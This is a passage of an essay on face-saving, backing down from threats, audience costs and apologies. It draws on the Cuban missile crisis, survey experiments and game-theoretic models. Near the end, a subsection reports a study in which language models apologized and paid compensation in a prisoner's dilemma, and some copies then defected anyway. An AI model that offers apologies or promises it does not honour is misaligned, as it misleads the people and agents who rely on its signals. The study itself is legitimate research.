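The Americans also needed an innocent explanation for the withdrawal. In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti describe how officials presented it as a modernization, with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing obsolete and vulnerable missiles. For consistency, they had to remove the Jupiters from Italy as well. They added newer Sergeant missiles to replace the old Corporals, to make the plan more convincing to the Italians. Unlike the Soviet Union in Cuba,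 the United States could plausibly say that it had meant to remove its missiles anyway. Robert Kennedy says in *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous memoir of the crisis, that the president had ordered their removal some time before.

Many people suspected a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost everyone he spoke to suspected one. Some pointed to the April 1 deadline for starting the removals, about five months after the crisis. When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, raised the possibility, Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara denied it. McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also denied it to Congress, but did not convince Senator John Stennis.

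Only nine American officials knew about the deal to withdraw the Jupiter missiles, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among them. Some State Department officials, unaware that the president had promised the withdrawal, argued for postponing it. The surviving officials who knew about the deal did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. That year Theodore Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that he had cut Robert Kennedy's explicit statement that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

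The formula protected the administration for more than 25 years, even though many people saw through it. As in Goffman's working acceptance, suspicious allies could go along with the official explanation as long as nobody produced proof. The secrecy also made Kennedy look less flexible in the public record than he had been, and secret concessions may have distorted the records of other standoffs in the same way.

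Secrecy protected Kennedy from his allies and voters, but Khrushchev knew about the concession, so Kennedy needed to describe it to him favorably. Rusk said he had wanted the Soviets told about the removal of the Jupiter missiles only as information, since the missiles were coming out anyway. In his telegram, Dobrynin called it an understanding and reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the term. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, calls it a "hedged promise". These descriptions let the Americans deny making a trade while the Soviets regarded the removal as part of the settlement.

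The formula helped Khrushchev less. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy expected the assurance to help Khrushchev explain himself to his colleagues in the Presidium, the Soviet leadership. But Khrushchev couldn't mention it publicly, so outsiders saw him retreat in return for only the promise about Cuba. How much the secret offer mattered is uncertain. Bernstein found that the documents did not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to accept public humiliation.

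### Why a government might threaten in private

Kennedy made his demand on television and then had to hide part of the settlement. A government can avoid some of this difficulty by making the threat in private. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, shows with a model that when the threatened leader also has a domestic audience, a private threat can, in equilibrium, be as compelling as a fully credible public one. Private threats are usually considered weak because a leader can abandon one without her public noticing. In the model, secrecy does make the threat less credible, but it also lets the target give in without punishment at home. Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska-Canada boundary dispute. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarizes the motive for secrecy as a wish not to arouse public sentiment in the threatened state.

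The two effects can trade off, as in this example, which uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Kurizaki's model. Suppose a government would lose 30 by giving up a piece of territory and 40 by fighting over it. It would lose a further 20 if its public saw it yield to a threat.

| | Public threat, certain to be carried out | Private threat, 80% likely to be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of yielding** | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 |
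| **Expected cost of refusing** | 40 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| **Better choice** | Refuse | Yield |

The private threat succeeds here as long as it stays secret and the target thinks the other side is more than 75% likely to carry it out. Even at 80%, the target would do better to refuse if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that its public would find out.

Evidence from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 suggests that private statements can be credible. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the crisis. Private Soviet statements affected the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, apparently because they were more precise and less noisy. Actions had more influence than either. These results concern what American officials believed. They don't show that secrecy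 made anyone more willing to concede, which is the other half of Kurizaki's argument.

A survey experiment with American citizens found the opposite ranking. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a preprint, reports that both kinds of threat made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and that public threats had a slightly larger effect. The respondents judged a hypothetical crisis, whereas the Berlin documents record the judgments of officials responding to a real one. Kurizaki's argument could hold under either result, because Kurizaki already assumes that private threats may be less credible.

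### When others reject the new reading

A graceful reinterpretation is much harder if the opponent works against it, as the Chinese Communists did with their pressure on Quemoy after 1958. Schelling suggests that this pressure let them stir up trouble when they liked, while keeping each crisis under control, and aggravate the differences between Washington and Chiang. If he was right about their motives, they preferred keeping the United States in its predicament to getting an early withdrawal. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba badly enough to help Khrushchev explain their removal.

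Other countries can also reject a country's reinterpretation of its commitment. Schelling recalls that Rome declined to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal, who destroyed it. When the Romans then sought allies among other Spanish cities, the Volciani told them to look where no one had heard what happened to Saguntum.

A way out also weakens a commitment before anyone uses it. If an employer knows that a union can accept fringe benefits without admitting defeat, it has less reason to believe that the union will strike for $2 an hour. Schelling says that this weakening puts the committed party at a disadvantage.

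### Small probes

An opponent who isn't sure where a commitment begins can find out through small violations. Schelling compares this with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, never doing anything very different from what his parents have just allowed. States do something similar when they stop a convoy or fly over a border. If they meet resistance, they say the incident was accidental or unauthorized; otherwise, they continue or go further, and treat the first incident as a precedent.

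Calling an intrusion an accident saves face because it lets the intruder withdraw without admitting that anyone forced him to. It also gives the other side an excuse to let the incident pass. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across a border, and an East German official blocking the Autobahn to Berlin may really not have received his orders. Both governments can avoid a fight this way, but the commitment may shrink a little each time.

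These tests tend to occur at the edges of a commitment. The Soviets left West Berlin proper alone, but there was some maneuvering over Steinstücken, a small enclave outside the city limits that belonged to the western sector, and over whether the Western commitment covered a corridor to it.

Even an explicit warning may not cover everything an opponent can do. In 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and France announced that it would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, until it withdrew. This put pressure on France without quite justifying a military response.

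Probing a commitment becomes dangerous when the opponent misjudges how far it can go before provoking a response. Before the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter that left out South Korea, but said that other obligations, especially to the United Nations, would cover countries outside it. Whoever decided on the invasion may have concluded from this that the United States would stay out, but it fought. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision, but he thought the war might have begun as an incident meant to be too small to provoke an American response.

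He suggested that a country that can't always enforce its commitments in detail might discourage probes by cultivating a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If it sometimes reacts to a minor violation it could have ignored, opponents will be less confident about using its loopholes. But the reputation requires it to refuse some of the excuses that would otherwise let both sides back away from a small incident.

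## Giving a reason for backing down, and what audiences make of it

Reinterpreting a commitment works only while people can believe the new interpretation. In his first inaugural address, in 1861, Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the Southern states. After Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter that April, he imposed a blockade and brought troops to Washington, but wrote that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". At the end of June he authorized an attack on Southern forces at Manassas Junction, in Virginia, which was hard to describe as anything but an invasion. A leader who has no believable interpretation left can still admit the change of course and give a reason for it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) uses Lincoln's reversal to introduce an experiment on how the public judges leaders who do this.

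### The public as enforcer

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of audience costs in 1994. An audience cost can arise when a leader makes a threat in front of a public that can punish him for not carrying it out. He may become less popular, meet more opposition to his other policies or lose office, and in the worst cases be imprisoned or executed. Fearon thought the public would care about the "international loss of credibility, face, or honor", apart from its view of the issue in dispute. The voters are like the third party who holds the bet in Schelling's example of the house buyer. The opponent can't easily pay millions of voters to cancel the bet, but the leader can try to persuade them not to collect.

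Political scientists disagree about why voters would want to punish a leader who backs down. Guisinger and Smith (2002) argued that citizens value their country's reputation for honesty in negotiations and punish leaders who damage it. Others think that an empty threat makes the leader look incompetent. The disagreement matters for how well an excuse works, because a reason that shows the leader's good judgment may do little to show that the country keeps its word.

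Historical records are a poor guide to how heavily audiences punish leaders for backing down. A leader who expects a heavy penalty will avoid making the threat, so the largest audience costs should seldom appear in the record. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments.

### Measuring the penalty

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence. Its American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to use force if the attack continued, but then did not. In both versions the invasion continued and American troops stayed home, so any difference in ratings of the president came from the threat.

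The empty threat raised disapproval of the president by 16 percentage points. Of the respondents who disapproved, 72% gave his inconsistency as the reason, or 61% after Tomz excluded those who thought he had incompetently misread the situation. Disapproval rose more when the president had escalated further before backing down, for example with a display of force.

The penalty also exists outside the United States. Researchers repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, Israel and India, with about 2,000 people in each country, and found a clear penalty in all four. It was about three times as large in the other three countries as in India. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, reports that earlier studies had consistently found that, whichever party they support, people disapprove of leaders who jeopardize the country's credibility.

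Tomz compared a leader who backs down with one who never made a threat. But a leader who has already made a threat has to choose between backing down and fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck objected that Tomz had left out the political damage a leader suffers by going to war, and that without it nobody could say whether the public's reaction would make a threat credible. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president after every outcome, including war. The president's rhetoric affected how much approval he lost by backing down.

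### New information

*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) reports an experiment in which some respondents read that the president had dropped his threat after receiving new information. Of these, 39% approved of his conduct, compared with 33% of those who read about a president who had stayed out from the start. The experiment found no remaining penalty for backing down with this reason, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the public rewards a justified retreat.

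Levy and colleagues used the same treatment in 2014 with 2,226 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The president in the scenario either threatened to send forces against an invader or said that the United States would stay out. He then either sent them or did not, which made four groups. Two more groups read about a president who gave a reason for reversing himself. The president who dropped a threat cited new information suggesting that involvement was not in the country's interest, along with agreement from military experts.

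When the president gave no reason for dropping his threat, 29% of respondents approved of him, compared with 51% for a president who had promised to stay out and did. The empty threat lowered his approval by 22 points, somewhat more than the 16 in Tomz's experiment, though 16 is within the margin of error. When he gave the reason, approval of the same retreat rose to 65%.

The public was supposed to hold the president to his threat, but it preferred backing down to fighting if he gave a reason. The president who carried out his threat had 53% approval. Backing down was 24 points less popular than fighting when he gave no reason, and 12 points more popular when he gave one.

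The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a real leader could achieve this. Respondents read as fact that the president had received the information and that the experts agreed. A real public would hear this from the president, and his opponents could dispute it. Respondents who read the reason also learned that intervention was a bad idea, which the people judging the consistent president never learned. Some of the 65% may have approved of a sensible policy rather than forgiven a broken threat, and a president who had stayed out from the start on the same expert advice might have done just as well.

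In a follow-up survey, Levy and his colleagues tested which part of the reason mattered. New intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for backing down when presented alone, and intelligence had a slightly larger effect. The sample was younger, better educated and more male than the American public, but the researchers found similar results when they analyzed subgroups by sex or education.

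### Breaking a promise to stay out

The same experiment also tested broken promises of restraint, like Lincoln's. Among respondents who read that the president had said the United States would stay out and then sent troops, 41% approved, 12 points lower than for a president who had threatened force and used it. Approval rose to 51% when the president cited new information that involvement was in the country's interest, again with expert agreement. That was not statistically distinguishable from approval of the president who had carried out the threat.

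People may punish this reversal less because they supply the excuse themselves. Among respondents who had not heard a reason, those judging a president who entered a war were 8 points more likely to think he had received new information than those judging one who backed out. This doesn't explain why they assumed so.

The wording may also have mattered. The president threatened to act if the attack continued, so respondents could easily see that he had not done what he said. The promise to stay out had no stated conditions, and Levy and colleagues suspect that many people heard it as a promise to stay out "at this time". If so, its vagueness protected the president, just as vague wording on Quemoy protected Eisenhower. This remains a guess, because Levy and colleagues did not vary the wording.

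### Inconsistency or incompetence

Respondents who read about an unexplained retreat have to guess the reason, and they may decide that the president misjudged the enemy or should never have made the threat. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that earlier experiments therefore mixed the penalty for inconsistency with a penalty for apparent incompetence. A Duck of Minerva blog post about the research, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), attributes a 28% drop in approval to incompetence, far more than it attributes to inconsistency.

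This would explain why new information works so well. A president who cites it is just as inconsistent, but the retreat looks like good judgment. Answers to follow-up questions in Levy and colleagues' experiment partly fit this account. An unexplained retreat raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, and giving the reason removed much of that increase.

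Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, however. Sending troops after promising to stay out made respondents only 8 points more likely to call the president incompetent, yet it lowered his approval by 12 points. It also made them over 30 points more likely to say that other countries would doubt future American promises. People seem to object to a broken promise to some extent even when they don't think the leader is incompetent.

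### Reasons for a Chinese public

Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, but many analysts think that nationalist opinion limits their freedom to compromise over territory. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested ways of easing that pressure in a survey experiment conducted in China in 2015. The respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Four approaches appeared to make the public less bellicose:

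- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- pointing to the economic cost of a war

American military threats, by contrast, could make the Chinese public more hostile and so prevent de-escalation. This resembles a result from Johnson's board game, in which men anxious about their image treated a threatened fine as a personal attack. A government already looking for a way to retreat may find retreating harder once an outsider threatens it, because a concession then looks like obedience. The experiment used a hypothetical crisis, and a public that had watched a real one on the news for weeks might be harder to calm.

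More recently, Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* sets out an experiment with eight conditions to test phrases the Chinese government might use to justify a reversal. In the scenarios where it retreats from a threat, the government says that China is putting its broader interests first or avoiding a strategic trap. In those where it escalates after promising restraint, it blames foreign entanglement or a betrayal of trust. Both justifications for escalating put the responsibility on someone else, which an appeal to new information need not do. Han and Fu presented the design at a conference in 2025 and hypothesized that the Chinese public would disapprove of both kinds of reversal.

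### Doing something smaller

Leaders who drop a threat of force often take some other action instead. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, calls this "backing up", as when a president who has threatened military action imposes sanctions instead. Most earlier experiments studied only leaders who made a threat and then did nothing. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, cites Lin-Greenberg's work as showing that a substitute action reduces the penalty leaders face for retreating.

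Sanctions can serve as an excuse for backing down in two ways. A leader can say that he promised to punish the aggressor and has done so, and people who mainly wanted the aggressor to suffer get part of what they wanted. But sanctions usually cost something, and they can prolong the dispute. If Japan has to endure sanctions so that Chinese leaders can look firm, Japanese leaders may need a face-saving way to respond.

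The table below summarizes these results. Percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different samples. The last two rows give only the direction of the effect.

| Study | Reason or substitute | Approval if the leader is consistent | Approval of a reversal with the reason | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levendusky and Horowitz | New information, after a threat | 33% | 39% | Removes all of it |
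| Levy and colleagues | New information and expert agreement, after a threat | 51% | 65% | Removes all 22 points and adds 14 |
| Levy and colleagues | New information and expert agreement, after a promise to stay out | 53% | 51% | Removes 10 of 12 points |
| Quek and Johnston | Sanctions, peaceful identity, UN mediation or economic cost | – | – | Eases public pressure |
| Lin-Greenberg | A milder action in place of force | – | – | Reduces it |

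### Whether audience costs decide real crises

An experiment can show that people dislike empty threats without showing that governments act on that dislike. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for evidence of the mechanism in crises since 1945 and found very little. They gave four explanations. Leaders consider it imprudent to commit themselves with unambiguous threats. The public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. The public also cares about national honor whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies don't reason about the democratic public as the theory expects. Where the public had opposed the use of force, they found no case in which it punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

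Trachtenberg (2012) reached a similar conclusion from a historical study of about a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them.

*Trade Rage* reports an experiment in which Americans read about a president who either kept existing trade policy, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. They disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. If people think a threat was a bad idea, they may be relieved when the leader drops it.

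During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedys hid the understanding that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, partly because they feared punishment at home. But the president had never threatened to keep the missiles there. The danger was that voters and allies would object to the concession itself, which they could have done even if he had said nothing in public about Turkey.

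Defenders of the theory can reply that the historical search was bound to find little, because leaders avoid the threats their publics would punish them most for abandoning. This is a good reason not to conclude that the penalty is zero, but it also supports part of the objection, because a government that avoids such threats isn't using its public to strengthen its bargaining position, at least not often.

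*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* replies more directly by estimating audience costs for individual countries from actual disputes. The estimates suggest that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because the costs help it stand firm and make its opponent back down. Higher costs also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and this second effect is larger, so higher costs everywhere would produce more peace. A free press, rules for appointing or removing the executive, and historical rivalries all affect the size of a country's costs. But nobody observes the costs directly, so the method infers them from what governments did, assuming that they behaved as a particular model of bargaining predicts. Someone who shares Snyder and Borghard's doubts about how governments reason would also doubt that assumption.

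The experimenters and the historians could both be partly right. The experiments measure a penalty for leaders who retreat without explanation, but actual leaders almost always explain themselves. If a believable reason can remove most or all of the penalty, historians would seldom find a leader whom the public punished for an empty threat, even though voters dislike empty threats as much as Tomz's respondents did.

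### What the opponent concludes

The surveys on justified retreats measure what a leader's own public thinks, but the opponent, who decides whether to believe the next threat, may judge the same retreat differently. Levy and colleagues asked their American respondents whether other countries would believe US threats and promises in future. Giving a reason did more to repair the president's image of competence and the country's general reputation than to repair this credibility. The respondents were guessing what foreigners would think, so the result is weak evidence about actual foreign governments, but even this sympathetic audience saw that an excuse might not work abroad.

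If an audience at home forgives backing down for a good reason, the next threat can be weaker. In the game of chicken from the first section, suppose A loses an extra 12 if it yields without a good reason, but only an extra 2 if it has one. Against a firm opponent, A would then yield only if it had a reason. B has to choose before it knows whether A will find one. If the probability that A finds one is r, standing firm gives B an average of r − 10(1 − r), and yielding gives it −1, so B should stand firm only if r is above 9/11, or about 82%. A's threat can therefore still work if A occasionally has an excuse, but not if it can nearly always produce one.

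The content of the reason also matters to the opponent. Japan could draw different conclusions from the four approaches that Quek and Johnston tested. If Chinese leaders say that a war would cost too much, Japan may infer that it would also cost too much next year. An appeal to China's peaceful identity has the same weakness, since that identity won't change before the next dispute. Accepting mediation reveals less about how China would behave in another crisis, and imposing sanctions shows that it is still willing to bear some cost. Citing information that concerns only the present dispute should do the least damage, if the opponent believes it. These are inferences that an experiment on Chinese citizens can't test.

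The opponent may pay more attention to the retreat than to the explanation, just as Soviet actions counted for more than Soviet statements in the Berlin documents that Katagiri and Min studied.

Foreign observers do take a government's domestic audience into account, though. For *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, experts across the Indo-Pacific judged a hypothetical crisis between their country and China, then judged it again after Beijing, in the scenario, had issued a public threat, encouraged outrage online and allowed street demonstrations. The second time, they thought China more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down. This is roughly what Fearon's theory predicts, even for a government without competitive elections. But the policies they favored in response generally ran against Beijing's interests. A Chinese government that had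 stirred up its public this way would also need to give it a better reason for any later retreat.

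## Apology after a broken commitment

An excuse works only if people accept that the leader had a good reason to change course. Sometimes he had no such reason and has to admit that he was wrong. Suppose a government promised its neighbor 50,000 tons of grain by March and delivered none. If it blames a dock strike, it is claiming that the failure doesn't predict how it will behave next year. If it admits that it sold the grain elsewhere at a higher price and should not have, it looks worse, but both governments agree that the promise was binding. An excuse adds an exception to the promise, and after a few more exceptions the neighbor could rely on very little of it.

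Goffman later described a person who apologizes as splitting into a guilty part and a part that condemns the offense and sides with the rule. The person gives up some face now so that others will treat him as someone who accepts the rule. *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* argues that after forgiveness, the victim should stop holding the wrong against the offender, who must not repeat it. On this account, compassion can justify forgiving someone, but only an apology can earn forgiveness.

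An apology therefore usually implies a new promise, and the person making it has just broken one. It needs some further source of credibility.

### Ho's signaling model

In economics, a signal is an action that lets others infer something they can't observe directly. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, models apologies this way. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, restate the model for a firm and its customer:

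1. The firm is either reliable or unreliable. It knows which, but the customer has only an estimate.
2. The firm delivers a result that depends partly on its reliability and partly on luck. The customer sees a bad result without knowing its cause.
3. The firm decides whether to apologize, at some cost to itself.
4. The customer revises her estimate, learns how good the alternative is, and stays if the firm still looks better.

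The firm apologizes if it expects the extra profit from keeping the customer to exceed the cost of apologizing. The customer learns something from the apology only if reliable firms are more willing to apologize than unreliable ones. This can happen if apologizing costs reliable firms less, if they gain more from keeping the customer, or if the two kinds of firm fail in different situations. Halperin and colleagues think the difference in gains matters most with repeat customers, who will eventually discover that a firm is unreliable and leave anyway.

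An invented example shows why the cost matters. Suppose half of the firms that deliver a bad result are reliable. Keeping the customer is worth 20 to a reliable firm and 5 to an unreliable one. The customer's chance of staying equals the probability she assigns to the firm being reliable. If reliable firms would apologize, she takes silence as a sign of unreliability.

| Cost of apologizing | Reliable firms that apologize | Unreliable firms that apologize | Customer's estimate that an apologizing firm is reliable |
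|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | All | 50% |
| 3 | All | Two thirds | 60% |
| 4 | All | One quarter | 80% |
| 6 | All | None | 100% |
| 25 | None | None | – |

When apologizing is free, every firm does it, so an apology leaves the customer's estimate that the firm is reliable at 50%, although she would notice if it were missing. When an apology costs 3, an unreliable firm that apologizes has a 60% chance of keeping a customer worth 5 to it, which just covers the cost. Above a cost of 5, only reliable firms find apologizing worthwhile, and above 20, no firm does.

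Instead of paying money, a firm that says "I won't do it again" may be accepting a harsher penalty for its next failure. Suppose the customer will stay after an apology but leave at once if the firm fails again. If reliable firms fail 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, an unreliable firm that apologizes is five times as likely as a reliable one to lose her on the next delivery. It may prefer to say nothing and let her judge it on its overall record.

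However, Halperin and colleagues point out that this arrangement would not survive renegotiation. Once the apology has convinced the customer that the firm is reliable, she has no reason to leave over one more failure. If unreliable firms expect her to stay, they will apologize too. Halperin and colleagues suggest that emotion may help maintain the arrangement, because an angry customer may leave even when she would be better off staying.

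In a VoxEU column, Ho ranks "it wasn't my fault" as perhaps the least effective kind of apology, because the speaker gives up the least by saying it. It can still work if the speaker has proof that would be hard to fake. The government that blamed a dock strike could, for example, invite its neighbor to inspect the idle port.

### Contrition after a mistake

A party can also make amends for a mistake by accepting retaliation without striking back. Game theorists study this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a party that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. Each then gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

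Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other party's previous move. It does well until somebody defects by accident. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund analyzed in *The Logic of Contrition* (1997), also keeps track of who is in the wrong. A party that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other party retaliates. In the table below, C means cooperate, D means defect, and party A defects by mistake in round 2.

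| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, tit-for-tat** | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| **B, tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | C | D |
| **A, contrite** | C | D (mistake) | C | C | C |
| **B, contrite** | C | C | D | C | C |

With ordinary tit-for-tat, A retaliates in round 4 for B's defection in round 3, even though A provoked it. The two then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them, and each averages 0.5 per round instead of 1. With the contrite version, A recognizes that B's defection was justified and does not retaliate. A gains 2 and then loses 1, while B loses 1 and then gains 2, so each totals 1 over those two rounds instead of 2. From round 4 on, they cooperate again.

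Contrition fails if the two players disagree about who was at fault. Suppose A cooperates in round 2 but B mistakenly sees a defection. B retaliates, and A, which has done nothing wrong, treats this as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. B sees a second offense, and they alternate retaliations as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat. An explicit apology might reveal the misunderstanding, but A has no reason to offer one.

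### How much an apology has to cost

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, use the same game to find out when explicit apologies survive competition with other strategies. They simulate a population of 100 agents who meet at random, play about ten rounds on average and sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Agents are more likely to imitate others who are more successful.

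Before playing, an agent can give up a small part of its payoff to propose that both cooperate in every round. If the other accepts and one of them later defects, the defector gives the other 4 units of payoff as compensation and the agreement ends. When agents can't apologize, the most successful ones usually propose agreements, keep them, and defect in every remaining round after an agreement breaks down. This vengeful strategy leads to more cooperation than in a population that can't make agreements, but one accidental defection can end a profitable relationship.

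Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a defector save the agreement by apologizing and making a payment to the other agent, and they varied the size of this payment. The results depend on how it compares with the cost of cooperating, which is 1:

- **Above 1**, agents who cooperate, apologize for their accidents and forgive others who do the same become the most successful. They do best when the payment is between 1 and 4, and cooperation rises above the level that revenge alone achieves.
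- **Below 1**, agents who make agreements with no intention of keeping them take over. They defect and apologize in every round, and cooperation falls below the level in the population that only takes revenge.

An agent that defects instead of cooperating saves 1 but must then pay for the apology, so it gains from defecting only if the apology costs less than 1. If the apology costs 0.5, the defector earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per round against an honest partner, which is 0.5 more than it would earn by cooperating. The partner pays 1 to cooperate and receives 0.5, so it loses 0.5. If the apology costs 2, the defector earns nothing and the honest partner earns 1, as much as it would from another honest agent. For honest agents to beat those who accept agreements but never pay to propose them, the payment must be slightly above 1, at about 1.19 with the numbers in the simulation.

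The payment that comes with an apology can also be too large. When accidents are common, apologizing remains the best strategy until the payment reaches about 7, after which revenge is best again. In another version, agents chose how much to pay and how much to demand from others. Those who demanded more than they would pay always did badly.

The simulation assumes that every agent knows how much the other would have given up by keeping a promise. Governments seldom know this about one another. The neighbor that never received its grain may not know what price the other government got, so it can't easily tell whether an offer of compensation exceeds the profit from breaking the promise.

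### Apologies for late Uber rides

Halperin and colleagues tested Ho's model on 1.5 million Uber customers in six large American markets in 2017. List was Uber's chief economist at the time, and Halperin and Muir were economists there. Customers entered the experiment after a ride among the latest 5% in their city, generally one that arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after the original estimate. Uber's data suggested that such a ride would otherwise lower a customer's later spending by 5–10%.

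An hour after the ride, Uber emailed customers in seven of the eight groups. The eighth, the control group, received nothing. Each email contained one of three apologies, a $5 coupon, or both. In the basic apology, Uber regretted that the trip had taken longer than estimated. In the second, it said the bad estimate was its fault, and in the third, it promised that it was working to do better. The table shows approximate changes in spending compared with the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons.

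| Apology | No coupon, after 7 days | $5 coupon, after 7 days | No coupon, after 84 days | $5 coupon, after 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +1.5% | – | +0.8% |
| Basic | +0.7% | +1.5% | −0.9% | +0.9% |
| Admits fault | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.6% | +1.1% |
| Promises to do better | −0.2% | +0.8% | −1.4% | −0.6% |

After a week, none of the apologies without a coupon had a statistically significant effect, while three of the four coupon groups were spending significantly more. By day 84, customers who had received only an apology were spending slightly less than those who had received nothing, and the difference was significant when Halperin and colleagues combined the three apology-only groups. The coupon affected spending more than the apology did, as Ho's model predicts. But the coupon worked about as well without an apology, so the experiment doesn't show that people want an apology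 with their compensation.

The discount's effect on spending may depend on when it is sent. Halperin and colleagues compared the discount with a $5 coupon that Uber sent at random times, which lowered spending, net of discounts, by 8.3%. Customers could use that coupon several times in one week, though, so the two offers weren't equivalent. Via, another ride-sharing company, found a similar contrast in its own experiment. A $5 coupon raised net spending after a bad ride but had no significant effect at a random time.

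Some customers had further late rides, and Halperin and colleagues randomly varied whether they received further apologies. The first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2% in the short run, and a second had no significant effect. Customers who received a third then spent less than customers who had also had three late rides but received only two apologies with coupons. Halperin and colleagues think each apology acts as a promise that the failure was exceptional, so the next failure breaks that promise too. Repeated apologies without coupons had no significant effect.

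The wording may matter more than these results suggest, because customers opened only about 30% of the emails. An earlier experiment by Abeler and colleagues on an auction website found that an apology worked better than money. The seller in that experiment asked unhappy customers to change a bad rating, which they could do for free, and they may have seen the offer of money as a bribe. If so, compensation works better when customers aren't asked for forgiveness in return.

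### Apologies between language models

Compensation also has to matter to the one who offers it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies between large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. They told two copies of the same model how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologize, and then asked both for their next move. In a second experiment, a model that apologized could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other's penalty points.

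After defecting against a cooperating partner, models differed sharply in how often they offered compensation and how often mutual cooperation followed. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both copies cooperated next in all 29. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered it in only 8 trials, and both copies cooperated next in all 8. Mistral Large 3 offered it in all 30 trials, but both copies cooperated next in just one. Claude Opus 4.8 offered it in 14 trials, 3 of which led to mutual cooperation. When it apologized without offering compensation, mutual cooperation followed in 9 of 16 trials.

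In Ho's model, a costly apology is informative because an unreliable firm would rather keep its money. But Mistral's copies paid and then defected in 12 of the 30 trials. The transfer may not have been a sacrifice for them, since the game ended after the next move and the points affected nothing else. The models also chose whether to pay, so the comparison doesn't show what effect compensation had. Still, someone who receives a costly apology from one of these models can't assume it means what it would from a person.

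### When denial repairs more trust

Admitting fault can do more harm than good if the admission reveals dishonesty. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apology with denial in an experiment that *Promises and Lies* summarizes. Participants acted as hiring managers and watched a recorded interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. They trusted her more if she apologized than if she denied the accusation when it concerned incompetence, but the reverse was true when it concerned a breach of integrity.

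Kurt Dirks explains in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a WashU news release about the research, that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any later show of repentance. An incompetent person can learn, but someone who has cheated once has shown that she is willing to cheat. Fuoli and colleagues extended the comparison between apology and denial to organizations in a paper whose title includes the words "denial outperforms apology".

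A government that has publicly broken a promise usually can't deny it, but it can try to have the failure judged as incompetence rather than bad faith. If it promised grain to a neighbor, it might say that it meant to send the grain but badly misjudged its own harvest. Ho's theory includes a similar apology, in which a firm admits that it is bad at one kind of task to protect its reputation for good intentions. In the survey experiments on broken threats, however, voters seemed to punish leaders largely because they looked incompetent, so the apology that best protects trust in a government's promises abroad could also do its leader the most harm at home.

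### The *Pueblo* confession

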